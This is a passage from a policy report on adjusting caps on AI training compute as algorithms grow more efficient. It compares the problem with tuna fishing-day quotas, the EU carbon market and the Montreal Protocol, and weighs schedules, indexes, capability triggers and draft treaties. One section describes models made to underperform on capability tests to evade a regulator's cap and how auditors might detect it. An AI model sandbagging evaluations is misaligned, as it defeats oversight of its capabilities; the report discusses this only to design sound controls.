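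Calero would use the hard cap for dangers that may appear suddenly, such as loss of control over AI, and the tax for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. The tax weakens by itself because companies will pay more for compute as their algorithms improve. The per-run cap takes effect immediately, while limits on research take years to work. Companies could also earn a larger R&D allowance by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

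Under this scheme the regulator partly chooses g instead of just reacting to it. Calero suggests caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a cap that let experiment compute grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold would eventually lower g from 3 to about 1.7. The ceiling on training runs would then have to fall by about 42 percent a year instead of two thirds. But Calero admits that limits on individual companies might not slow the whole field. Companies learn from one another and from published research, so the caps would mainly hold back the leaders while others caught up. A regulator might also need a cap for the whole field.

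The main difficulty is deciding what counts as research. A large training run is one long job on thousands of connected chips, but R&D consists of many small jobs. Calero would count any compute that a company controls, including compute it buys, if the results help its R&D in some way. This covers failed runs and probably synthetic data, but not an internal chatbot for the finance department. The rule is sensible but very broad. For example, conversations with customers also help a company's R&D if it trains on them.

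An auditor could estimate a company's R&D compute by subtracting the compute it uses to serve customers from the total capacity of its chips. A dishonest company would label research as customer service, or split itself into several firms. Automated research makes mislabelling easier, because an AI agent that designs experiments uses the same model, on the same kind of chips, as one that writes software for a customer. The auditor couldn't tell them apart by counting FLOP, and would have to look at what the agents were working on.

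Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Those figures would narrow the range for σ and show how strongly an R&D cap affects g. A regulator that must set a cap before it has these figures would be safer assuming g stays the same and easing the cuts later if reference runs show that progress has slowed.

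## What have other quota systems done as their users became more efficient?

No regulator has run a quota system for compute, but fisheries managers and environmental regulators have dealt for decades with users who became more efficient. They have seldom tried to measure efficiency and cut the cap to match. Pacific island countries limit the number of tuna-fishing days they sell, and for years they kept that limit level. The European Union lowers its cap on carbon emissions by a set amount each year and withdraws some of the spare permits. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals by agreed dates, which they brought forward several times.

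### Selling days of fishing

The closest parallel to a compute cap is the Vessel Day Scheme, which limits tuna fishing in the waters of Tokelau and the eight Pacific island countries known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA). The scheme covers purse seiners, ships that surround a school of tuna with a large net and draw it closed at the bottom. It limits how many days these ships may fish, although the effect on the stock depends on how many tuna they catch. A compute cap similarly limits an input (FLOP) to control an output (capability).

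According to PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), the countries agree on a total number of fishing days each year and use a confidential formula to divide them. Each country then sells its days to fishing companies at or above a minimum price, as Hamer and Teears explain in *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (2026). A country that has used up its days can get more from one that has days to spare, but no country can save unused days for the following year. If a country exceeds its allocation by 100 days or more, its next allocation is cut by 120 percent of the excess. Every ship has to transmit its position at least once an hour, which helps reveal overruns. The penalty would be far too light if most of them went unnoticed.

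A ship's length determines how much quota it uses. For each day of fishing, a ship under 50 metres uses half a day of quota, and one over 80 metres uses a day and a half. Christoph's risk multiplier for compute permits works on the same principle, but length is easier to measure than risk.

The countries' difficulty is that a day of fishing doesn't always yield the same catch. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, gives the standard equation:

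catch = catchability × fishing effort × density of fish

Catchability corresponds to algorithmic efficiency in E = A × C. It rises when captains find fish faster or their nets work better, so the same number of days of fishing produces a larger catch. Fisheries scientists call this effort creep. It can come from more casts of the net per day or from more fish per cast.

Some of these gains arrive slowly, because crews have to learn to use new equipment. In an Australian prawn fishery, satellite navigation with a plotter raised a trawler's fishing power by 7 percent in the first year of use and by 12 percent in the third. Other gains come as jumps, and Hoyle cites an estimate that better radio communication doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners during the 1950s.

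### A few percent a year

In 2019 Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia reviewed 51 estimates of effort creep. Most were between 2 and 4 percent a year, Hoyle reports. The University of British Columbia gives the average as about 2 percent, enough to double a fleet's fishing power every 35 years. Palomares and Pauly also found that the estimate depends on how long a study lasts:

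creep in percent per year = 13.8 × (length of the study in years)^(−0.511)

Palomares and Pauly's formula for annual growth in fishing power gives about 4.3 percent for a 10-year study and 1.3 percent for a 100-year study. They suggest that short studies give high figures because researchers tend to do them when an effective new technology has just arrived. But long studies probably give figures that are too low, since they often miss new equipment on old ships and the knowledge crews build up. A regulator that measured algorithmic progress just after a breakthrough and projected that rate forward would overestimate later progress, as the short studies do for fishing.

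Later work gives a similar range. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* (Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) puts average creep at 3.5 percent a year worldwide, with 1.4 percent for industrial fleets and 5 percent for small-scale ones. Hoyle cites an estimate of 3.8 percent a year between 1993 and 2010 for purse seiners in the western and central Pacific. The table compares these rates with the historical estimate for AI training.

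| | Efficiency gain per year | Time to double | Yearly cut that would offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing fleets, long-run average | 2% | 35 years | 2% |
| Pacific purse seiners, 1993–2010 | 3.8% | 19 years | 3.7% |
| Small-scale fleets | 5% | 14 years | 4.8% |
| AI training | 200% (threefold) | 8 months | 67% |

Even slow gains in efficiency cause large errors if managers ignore them for long enough. Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022) tested old and new lobster traps against each other and used the results to correct catch records going back to 1928 (*Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*). The corrected records show that lobster numbers had fallen by 92 percent by 2019. The uncorrected records show a fall of only 70 percent, which overstates the number of remaining lobsters almost fourfold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year,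 ignoring it would produce an error of that size in about 14 months.

### Why the number of fishing days stayed level

PNA's rules oblige the countries to act if effort creep threatens to harm the fishery, but the countries have not responded by cutting days. PNA set the total at 45,033 days for 2020 and 2021, including 1,000 for Tokelau, and PNA's *TAE for 2025 for Purse Seine VDS* (2024) gives the same figure for 2025. The countries derived this total from the amount of fishing in 2010. They would have had to withdraw about 880 days in the first year to offset creep of 2 percent, and about 30,000 to offset a threefold gain in efficiency.

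Whether they should have cut the total depends on which measurement is right. Hoyle cites a 2021 study that estimated creep in PNA waters at 3 to 6 percent a year between 2006 and 2018. At those rates, the same number of days would have yielded 16 to 34 percent more fish in 2025 than in 2020, if fish were equally plentiful. But Hamer and Teears find no clear sign of creep since the scheme began in 2008. Ships still cast their nets slightly less than once per fishing day on average, and neither the catch per cast nor the catch per day has risen over the long term.

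Bad records probably explain part of the disagreement. From about 2010, captains increasingly logged days spent searching for fish as days in transit, which don't count as fishing. That made fishing days look too few and the catch per day too large. Hamer and Teears therefore use satellite tracking instead of logbooks, a change scientists made only in 2022. An AI developer that labelled research as customer service would distort its figures in the same way.

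Measured efficiency gains also depend on the estimate of the fish stock. Hamer and Teears divide the catch per day by the estimated stock of skipjack, the main species, to get a rough measure of catchability. This measure rose by about 2 percent a year under the previous stock assessment but is flat in PNA waters under the 2025 assessment. Some creep may still be hidden, because crews choose where to cast their nets and can keep their catches steady while the stock changes.

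Such doubt often leads managers to assume no creep. Scientists assessing Indian Ocean skipjack could not agree in 2020 whether to include it, so they ran their models with both zero and 1.25 percent. Several other tuna assessments leave it out, although Hoyle considers zero "rarely plausible". The choice has large effects. For Indian Ocean bigeye tuna, assuming creep of 1 percent a year lowered the estimated stock from 27 to 17 percent of its unfished level. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more than estimates of creep, so a compute regulator that waited for experts to agree might never lower its cap.

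The Pacific countries may also have been lucky in their timing. Tuna gather under floating objects, and between 1990 and about 2007 fleets switched from natural logs to their own drifting rafts, which they tracked with satellite buoys. The catch per cast around floating objects rose throughout that period, so most of the gain came before the scheme began. Newer buoys carry sonar that estimates how many fish are below, but the catch per cast has not risen since.

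Hamer and Teears suggest that the sonar may be unreliable, or that it may save fuel without increasing the catch. The scheme itself may also have limited the gains. A captain can't follow a promising raft into a country's waters without having bought days there, and owners have less reason to build longer ships if these use more quota. Or the cap may hardly have been binding. In 2024 the countries asked PNA's office for ways to deal with a "shortfall in effort", which suggests that ships weren't using all the available days. If so, companies had less reason to get more out of each day.

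### Limiting the gear or watching the fish

Managers have other ways to respond to effort creep. PNA's rules mention limits on ship length, storage capacity and the use of rafts, along with "any other necessary measure". Hoyle reports that regulators in the Indian Ocean allowed each purse seiner 300 active buoys, lowered the limit to 250 in January 2026 and will lower it to 225 in 2028. The most extreme case is the Dutch herring fishery, where the law prevented technical change and fishers barely innovated for more than 300 years.

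MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research would do something similar for AI, but they would be harder to enforce than rules on buoys, which inspectors can count. A better training method may be a few lines of code on a private server.

Managers can also adjust the number of days according to the state of the fish stock. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) does this for skipjack, using a procedure agreed in advance. The first run limited purse seine fishing to its 2012 level for 2024 to 2026. According to SPC's *WCPFC Skipjack Tuna Monitoring Strategy Report* (2026), the commission has extended these limits to 2027, when it will run the procedure again. Managers don't need to know the rate of creep, because a later run can lower the limit if the stock shrinks for any reason.

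The procedure still needs a reliable measure of the stock. It relies on catch rates from Japanese pole-and-line boats, few of which now fish near the equator. SPC considers the data good enough for the 2027 run but wants a solution before the next one in 2030. A compute regulator could face the same problem if it measured efficiency gains by comparing every new method with an old one that nobody used any more.

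Some fisheries limit both effort and catch. Squires, Maunder and colleagues note in *Effort rights-based management* (2017) that such hybrids are increasingly common, with one limit as the main control and the other as a supplement. For AI, the equivalent would be a compute cap combined with capability tests.

None of these responses was designed for the speed of algorithmic progress. A review every three years is adequate if efficiency rises by 2 or 4 percent a year, but if it triples every year, it grows 27-fold between reviews. Fish stocks can also recover after managers discover that they allowed too much fishing, but a dangerous model may be impossible to withdraw.

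### The EU carbon market's surplus

Companies in the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, needed fewer permits than regulators had expected. Power stations, factories and other installations must hand in one permit, called an allowance, for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. At first, governments gave out almost all allowances for free, and they used forecasts to decide how many to issue because they had no verified emissions data for most installations. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that emissions had been lower than the number of allowances, and the price of an allowance fell by about half within days. Companies could not save these allowances for use after 2007, so the price fell almost to zero that year.

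From 2008, companies in the EU's emissions trading system could bank unused allowances, which kept the price above zero but allowed a surplus to build up. The surplus grew because the financial crisis cut industrial output, companies could use cheap credits from projects abroad, and renewable power reduced the need to burn coal and gas. By 2013 it had reached about 2 billion allowances, roughly a year's emissions, and the price was below €5.

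The EU responded in two ways. First, it lowered its cap on a schedule. Since 2013 the cap has fallen each year by a set percentage of a historical baseline. The cut was 1.74% a year until 2020 and 2.2% from 2021. A 2023 reform raised it to 4.3% for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028, and removed another 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026. Because each cut is a percentage of the baseline rather than of the remaining cap, the cap would reach zero around 2040 at the current pace.

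A straight-line schedule like this gives companies years of notice, but it would work badly for compute. Suppose a compute cap starts at 100 units and falls by 4.3 units a year, reaching 78.5 after five years. If efficiency has tripled every year, those 78.5 units provide about 190 times as much effective compute as the original 100. A cap that fell by 67 units a year, enough to offset the first year's progress, would reach zero halfway through the second year.

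### Withdrawing unused permits

The EU's second response was the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year the European Commission publishes the number of unused allowances in circulation. Under the rules of the 2023 reform, the size of this surplus determines how many allowances go to auction over the following year:

| Unused allowances in circulation | What happens |
|---|---|
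| More than 1,096 million | Auctions shrink by 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Auctions shrink by the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Less than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The withheld allowances go into the reserve. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled those above a limit, beginning with about 2.5 billion that January. The allowance price rose from below €10 in 2017 to around €80 in 2022, although expensive gas and stricter climate targets contributed. The percentages and thresholds given here come from the 2023 reform, which also provided for a further review in 2026.

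The reserve partly solves a problem known as the waterbed effect. If a government closes a coal-fired power station, the owner no longer needs its allowances and can sell them to someone else, who then emits the carbon dioxide instead. Total emissions stay at the cap, just as total compute did when Company A sold its spare quota. With the reserve in place, some of the saving lasts. As long as the surplus is above 1,096 million and nobody uses the freed allowances, the reserve takes in 24 percent of them each year. After n years, the share it has absorbed is

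1 − 0.76^n

which is 56 percent after three years and 75 percent after five. If the reserve is already above its limit, the EU will cancel these allowances. A saving that comes after the surplus has disappeared has no such effect. It can even be counterproductive if companies see it coming, because they will expect cheap allowances later, bank fewer now and emit more in the meantime. Governments can avoid the problem by cancelling allowances themselves when they close a power station, which EU law permits.

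A compute regulator could withdraw unused quota in the same way, but this would offset only the efficiency gains that leave quota unused. If Company A doubles its efficiency and still uses all of its units, there is no surplus to withdraw. When better algorithms make each FLOP more valuable, developers will want more quota and bank less of it. A reserve modeled on the EU's might then even release extra permits just as capabilities were rising fastest.

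The EU's rule works for carbon because the permit covers the harm itself. A power station that becomes more efficient emits less carbon dioxide for the same electricity, and each remaining ton does no more damage than before, wherever it is emitted. At worst, efficiency makes the cap too easy to meet. But a FLOP can do more harm as algorithms improve, so a compute cap can become too loose even while every developer is short of quota.

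### The Montreal Protocol's moving deadlines

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty required industrialised countries to freeze the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. In 1990 the parties decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

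The parties could tighten the limits this quickly because Article 2(9) sets out an adjustment procedure. Expert panels assess the science and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then change the limits for any chemical the treaty already covers. They first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

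A compute treaty would benefit from a similar clause, since members could lower the cap without negotiating a new treaty each time, but the process would have to be faster. Under the Protocol, the secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and a decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. Algorithmic efficiency would triple in that year if it kept improving at its historical rate. Members would have to vote on a schedule of cuts several years ahead, or let a technical body make the cuts between meetings.

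The Protocol also weights substances by how much harm they do. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect per ton relative to that of CFC-11. The value is 10 for halon-1301 (used in fire extinguishers) and 0.055 for HCFC-22. The treaty limits the weighted total for each group of chemicals, so a producer can't increase the damage by switching to a more harmful chemical in the same group. The parties can revise the weights through the adjustment procedure.

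Weighted FLOP would be the equivalent for compute, and would partly answer Calero's objection that FLOP are not interchangeable. The weights for chemicals depend on their chemistry and how long they last in the atmosphere, so they rarely need more than small corrections. But the weight of a FLOP would depend on the developer's methods, which change every few months and are often secret.

Article 2(5) of the Montreal Protocol lets countries transfer production rights to each other, provided their combined production stays within their combined limits and they notify the secretariat of the terms and period. If one country may produce 60 units and another 40, the second can close its factories and let the first produce all 100. Producers can therefore shut inefficient plants as the market shrinks. This doesn't harm the ozone layer any further, because a ton of CFCs does the same damage whichever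 factory made it. Transferring compute quota could make a difference, because it could allow one country to carry out a training run too large for either country's quota alone.

The United States uses tradable allowances to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. A company that transfers ordinary HFC allowances to another generally gives up an extra 5 percent of the amount transferred, so each trade slightly reduces the total. A compute regulator could make the deduction larger when quota moves to a developer with more efficient methods. If the buyer got twice as much effective compute from each FLOP as the seller, halving the transferred quota would keep effective compute unchanged.

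Innovation helped the Montreal Protocol by giving companies substitutes for the banned chemicals. Once manufacturers could make refrigerators without CFCs, governments could bring the phase-out deadlines forward at little cost. Better algorithms would make cuts in training compute as easy to accept only for developers who are satisfied with the models they already have. Developers competing to build the most capable model would resist much harder than refrigerator makers did.

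Governments could also check one another by measuring the air, which did not depend on honest reporting. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. No such measurement exists for the algorithms a developer uses, so a compute regulator would have to rely on audits and reference runs.

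## By what rule should the cap be changed?

The safest rule is probably a default cut every year, plus further cuts whenever tests show that models are more capable than the regulator expected. The regulator needs a rule that works with poor information because nobody knows exactly how much algorithmic efficiency has improved. If the total gain, A(t), were known, the regulator could set the cap by multiplying the starting cap by the growth it permits and dividing by A(t).

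In the 2023 *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not say how fast it should fall or who should decide. A regulator could choose among five kinds of rule.

| Rule | What the regulator needs | How developers could game it | If progress suddenly speeds up |
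|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A forecast of efficiency growth | Lobbying for a slow schedule | The cap is too high until someone changes the schedule |
| Index of measured efficiency | Regular measurements of A | Hiding their best methods | The cap follows after a delay |
| Capability trigger | Tests of new models, including unreleased ones | Making models underperform, or postponing tests | The cap drops once a surprising model exists |
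| Discretion of a technical body | Any evidence it can get | Lobbying and selective disclosure | The cap may drop within a day, or not at all |
| Response to the quota price | Prices from auctions and trades | Bidding the price up or down | The price may move either way |

### Schedules, indexes and triggers

Under a fixed schedule, the regulator announces its cuts years ahead, for example by two thirds a year until 2032. Companies can plan their data centers around the cuts, and nothing they do later changes the next one. The cap is also hard to get around with existing methods because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* points out, a developer that uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a weaker model. The drawback is that the schedule depends on a forecast of how fast algorithms will improve.

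An index replaces the forecast with measurements from reference runs or audited logs. A developer's incentive to hide progress depends on the kind of cap. Suppose a developer with 20 percent of all compute doubles its efficiency while the others' efficiency stays the same. Under a per-run cap that follows the most efficient developer, hiding the gain lets it use twice as much compute per run as it otherwise could. Under an aggregate cap that follows average efficiency, hiding the gain keeps the total only 20 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and every other developer benefits equally.

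Single measurements are noisy, so the regulator would want to average several, but averaging makes the index lag behind current efficiency. An average over the past year describes efficiency about six months ago, and at the historical rate, efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.7 since then.

With a capability trigger, the regulator decides in advance to lower the cap by a set amount if models pass a certain test. Calero suggests automatic "circuit-breakers" of this kind because centralised decisions are slow. He gives several possible warning signs of runaway AI research, including large gains in researchers' productivity, a rising share of compute for AI systems that work inside the company, and rapid growth in Epoch AI's capability index.

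A trigger has the advantage of using evidence more closely tied to the danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a more distant one, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. A capability test also picks up gains from better data or post-training, which an efficiency index may miss.

Developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, says this is probably detectable. Auditors could train a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and AI systems could search the developer's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform. That would require very good access to the company. A developer could also, without breaking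 the rules, finish its most capable model just after a test instead of just before it.

### Who may change the limit, and by what vote?

Draft AI treaties mostly leave changes to the cap to someone's discretion. A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Member countries would meet at least once a year to review the limit, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. An international agency, whose creation the members would still have to negotiate, would adjust both figures. The draft contains no formula or voting rule for these changes.

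MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much more specific. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². For existing models, it would ban further training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A technical body would propose changes to these figures. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

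MIRI argues that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. That is true when the limit should stay where it is, but if the limit has to fall, either country could restore the outdated threshold after 30 days by refusing to approve the cut. MIRI relies on restrictions on research to make such cuts rare.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the treaty, appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The director-general has the same emergency power, but the council would decide whether a change lasts by seeking consensus for 24 hours and then taking a simple majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Cuts would survive more easily under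 this version, but it seems unlikely that the United States or China would sign it, because other countries could outvote them on their own AI industries.

A better compromise might be to keep the two vetoes but reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stays in force unless both countries vote to undo it. Neither government could then be sure of getting its compute back, so both would probably insist on narrow conditions for using the emergency power.

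A technical body also needs evidence to decide whether the limits need revision. Under MIRI's draft, it could get this evidence by testing models from the monitored runs. But those runs are allowed to use only approved methods, so the tests would show how capable models become with those methods and might miss a better one that a laboratory had developed in secret.

### Following the quota price

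A regulator could also adjust the cap according to the price of quota, withdrawing quota when the price falls below a floor and selling more when it rises above a ceiling. Prices are available daily and cost almost nothing to collect.

Better algorithms can raise or lower the quota price. In the earlier example of identical companies, each FLOP costs 0.01 to run on top of the price of its quota. Under one assumption about the value of compute, doubling efficiency halved the value of the last FLOP from 0.04 to 0.02, so the quota price fell from 0.03 to 0.01. Under another, the quota price rose from 0.03 to about 0.047. In the second case, a regulator with a price ceiling of 0.04 would release more quota because algorithms had improved, which is the opposite of what a capability limit requires. A large developer could also bid up the price to make the regulator release more.

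A price floor is much safer. Suppose the regulator auctions all quota and never sells below 0.03. Under the first assumption, each company would reduce its use from 5 FLOP to about 3.5 after efficiency doubled and to 2.5 after it quadrupled. Its effective compute would rise from 5 to 10, compared with 20 without the floor. Under the second assumption, the price stays above the floor, so the floor has no effect. If developers received their quota for free, the regulator would have to buy some back or charge a fee for each FLOP used to maintain the floor.

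### Prices versus quantities

The regulator could tax compute instead of capping it. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a tax or a cap is better when the regulator is unsure how valuable an activity is.

Suppose the regulator can either cap compute or set a tax that it expects to produce the same level of compute. It chooses the level at which the harm from one more unit equals the value it expects that unit to bring. Each unit developers add lowers the value of the next unit by m and raises its harm by h. Compute then turns out to be worth z more per unit than the regulator expected.

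Under the cap, developers use the same amount as before. Under the tax, they use z/m more units. The value of these units exceeds the tax on them by z²/2m, and their harm exceeds it by hz²/2m². The advantage of the tax over the cap is the difference:

z² × (m − h) ÷ 2m²

A tax is better if m is larger than h, meaning that harm rises only gradually, and a cap is better if harm rises steeply. For example, if m is $2 million and z is $4 million, the tax is better by $2 million when h is $1 million, and the cap is better by $6 million when h is $5 million. A threshold beyond which models become catastrophically dangerous would make h enormous, which would favor a cap.

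For this reason, Calero combines a hard cap for sudden dangers with a tax for gradual ones. He adds that a regulator trying to prevent runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would find it very difficult to pick the right tax rate. But companies can predict their costs better under a tax, and a cap that is too tight could ruin them.

Algorithmic progress changes the result, because it can make compute more valuable and more dangerous at once. Suppose each extra dollar of value per unit comes with c dollars of extra harm. The advantage of the tax becomes

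z² × (m − h − 2cm) ÷ 2m²

If c is one half or more, the tax is never better, even if h is zero, because developers would respond to a breakthrough by using more compute just when each FLOP had become more dangerous. If better algorithms instead make developers want less compute, c is negative and the tax does well. The choice therefore depends partly on the elasticity of demand for training compute, which nobody has measured.

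A fixed tax also loses its effect over time. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens that AI models produce, points out that a company pays half as much FLOP tax on the same 1,000 tokens if it needs half the compute. Taxing tokens solves this for models that serve customers, but a training run has no comparable output to tax. A training tax of $6 million per unit of compute would amount to only $2 million per unit of effective compute after efficiency tripled. The regulator would therefore have to raise the tax rate as efficiency improved, just as it has to lower a cap.

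Still, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), governments can introduce a tax quickly because they already have systems to collect taxes. A regulator worried about both kinds of harm could keep the cap as its main control and add a tax or price floor for compute use below the cap. The tax would discourage the least valuable uses, and setting the rate wrong would not let anyone exceed the cap.

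### Do shares of compute avoid the problem?

AI Futures Project proposes limiting the share of compute that American companies use to improve AI, and sets no limit in FLOP. In its main example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for training and capabilities research.

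Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would pay for all of the compute and then share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent in case companies found a way around the rule. It still assumes in its modelling that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

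A percentage doesn't go out of date in the same way as a number of FLOP, but it still loosens. Effective compute for research is now

E = A × share × total compute

If efficiency triples and the company's total compute doubles in a year, the same 5 percent share provides six times as much effective compute. The regulator would have to reduce the share to about 0.8 percent to keep effective compute constant. Under a fixed FLOP cap, effective compute would only triple.

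A share limit does correct itself if customers ask for no more answers as algorithms improve. Suppose a company uses 70 units of compute for customers, 25 for safety and 5 for capabilities. Better algorithms then cut the compute needed per answer by two thirds, while demand stays the same. Serving customers now takes 23 units, so the company may use 1.7 units for capabilities. If training has also become three times as efficient, effective compute for capabilities has not changed. But customers have usually responded to cheaper AI by using much more of it, so a regulator can't count on demand staying flat.

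Companies could also try to increase their research allowance. A company may use one unit of compute for capabilities research for every 14 it uses for customers and 5 it uses for safety, so it could raise its allowance by buying more chips and selling answers below cost. It could also have an outside firm generate training data and then buy the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

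This proposal would hold back capabilities through regular testing. The government would measure capabilities with something like Epoch AI's index, including private tests, and change the minimum shares in response. This makes the proposal a capability trigger applied to percentages. An advantage is that every company faces the same percentages, which makes it harder for a government to single one out.

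AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share would gain most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, although time is more valuable later, when progress is faster and more dangerous. Another of its options would do more at that later stage by allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago. In nine months, algorithms improve 2.3-fold if efficiency triples every year and 5.6-fold if it rises tenfold. The gap between the newest models and the ones doing research would therefore widen as progress sped up, and nobody would have to measure A.

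### Notice, banked quota and emergency cuts

Companies want long notice of a cut, but algorithms keep improving during the notice period. Over six months, efficiency rises 1.7-fold if it triples every year and 3.2-fold if it grows tenfold every year. Over 30 days, it rises 1.1-fold and 1.2-fold respectively. A schedule avoids most of this conflict because companies know the default cuts years ahead, and the regulator has to give short notice only for surprises.

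Small, frequent cuts work better than large, infrequent ones. If the cap is cut by two thirds once a year, effective compute can triple between cuts. Cutting it by about 9 percent every month gives the same yearly reduction but keeps effective compute from drifting by more than about 10 percent, if the forecast is right. A yearly conference like the one in Miotti and Wasil's draft could set the schedule without voting on each cut.

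The regulator also has to decide what to do about training runs already in progress. If the old cap applied to every run that began before a cut, developers would hurry to start very large ones. It would be better to apply the cap in force on the day a run is due to finish, which developers can look up in the schedule. An emergency cut would have to stop some runs before they finish. MIRI's draft gives the technical body the power to pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

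Banked quota can undo part of a cut in the cap. Suppose developers use 75 units of a 100-unit cap and bank 25. Efficiency then triples, and the regulator lowers the cap to about 33 units. If the banked quota keeps its face value, developers can use about 58 units in the second year, equivalent to 175 units at first-year efficiency. If the banked quota shrinks in proportion to the cap, the 25 units become about 8, and developers get 125 units of effective compute in the second year. The two-year total is then 200, the same as if nobody had banked anything. Developers who banked quota lose no effective compute, because 8 units now do as much as 25 did before.

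The regulator could make this automatic by issuing quota as a percentage of the current cap instead of a number of FLOP. An emergency cut larger than the measured efficiency gain would still leave holders of banked quota worse off, so they would rush to use their quota if they saw the cut coming. The regulator would have to make such cuts without warning and freeze banked quota at the same time. The Pacific tuna countries avoid this problem by not allowing banking.

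For an emergency in which even a sharp cut seems too risky, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. This would stop frontier training without anyone choosing a FLOP figure. But people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising at the historical rate, the cap would have to be about 42 percent lower after a six-month stop than before it.

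### Testing the rules on a year of tenfold progress

Suppose the regulator wants to keep the ceiling on effective compute constant. It expects efficiency to triple and lowers the cap a little every month to match, but efficiency rises tenfold. The regulator tests new models to check its forecast, but it learns about each change three months late. When the tests show that efficiency is 1.5 times what the schedule assumed, the regulator cuts the cap by an extra third. When efficiency reaches 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5) what the schedule assumed, it cuts the cap by another third.

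Efficiency is 1.5 times ahead of the schedule after about four months, but the regulator only finds out in the seventh month. By then developers can reach twice the ceiling. The extra cut to the cap lowers this to about 1.35 times the ceiling. It then rises again until the tests trigger another cut in the eleventh month, and at the end of the year developers can reach about 1.5 times the ceiling.

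The table compares this rule with others. The index and the trigger have the same three-month delay. The figures are illustrative and are given as multiples of the ceiling.

| Rule | Peak if efficiency triples | Peak if it rises tenfold | End of the tenfold year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level cap | 3.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Schedule alone | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Trigger alone | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Index alone | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
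| Schedule and trigger | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The index has the lowest peak in the tenfold year, but only if developers are honest. If they hid all their progress, the index would leave the cap unchanged and they could reach ten times the ceiling. The trigger alone would fail in the same way. With the combined rule, the default cuts would continue whatever the tests showed, so developers could reach at most 3.3 times the ceiling.

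The combined rule also works if fast progress continues. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the rule would trigger a cut about every four months, and effective compute would reach twice the ceiling before each one. A regulator that can't accept this could set the initial cap at half the level it considers safe, so that the peaks would be roughly at that level. It could also speed up the tests. Waiting for better information is the main danger, because a model trained in the sixth month still exists after the cut in the seventh.

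The combined rule would be too strict in a year when algorithms improved slowly. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold, the default cuts would leave developers with half the intended effective compute by December. The regulator could return the difference at the yearly review, after checking that the slowdown was real and that developers were not hiding progress.

### When may the cap rise again?

Returning quota after an overestimate only corrects the cap, so a technical body could do it. Raising the ceiling itself means accepting more capable models, and governments would probably want to make that decision themselves.

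Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that sets conditions for ending the agreement because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how an individual country may leave. He grades possible conditions for raising a compute limit by how well each tracks the real risk, how easily countries can verify it, how much sovereignty it preserves and whether it has a precedent.

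| Condition | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
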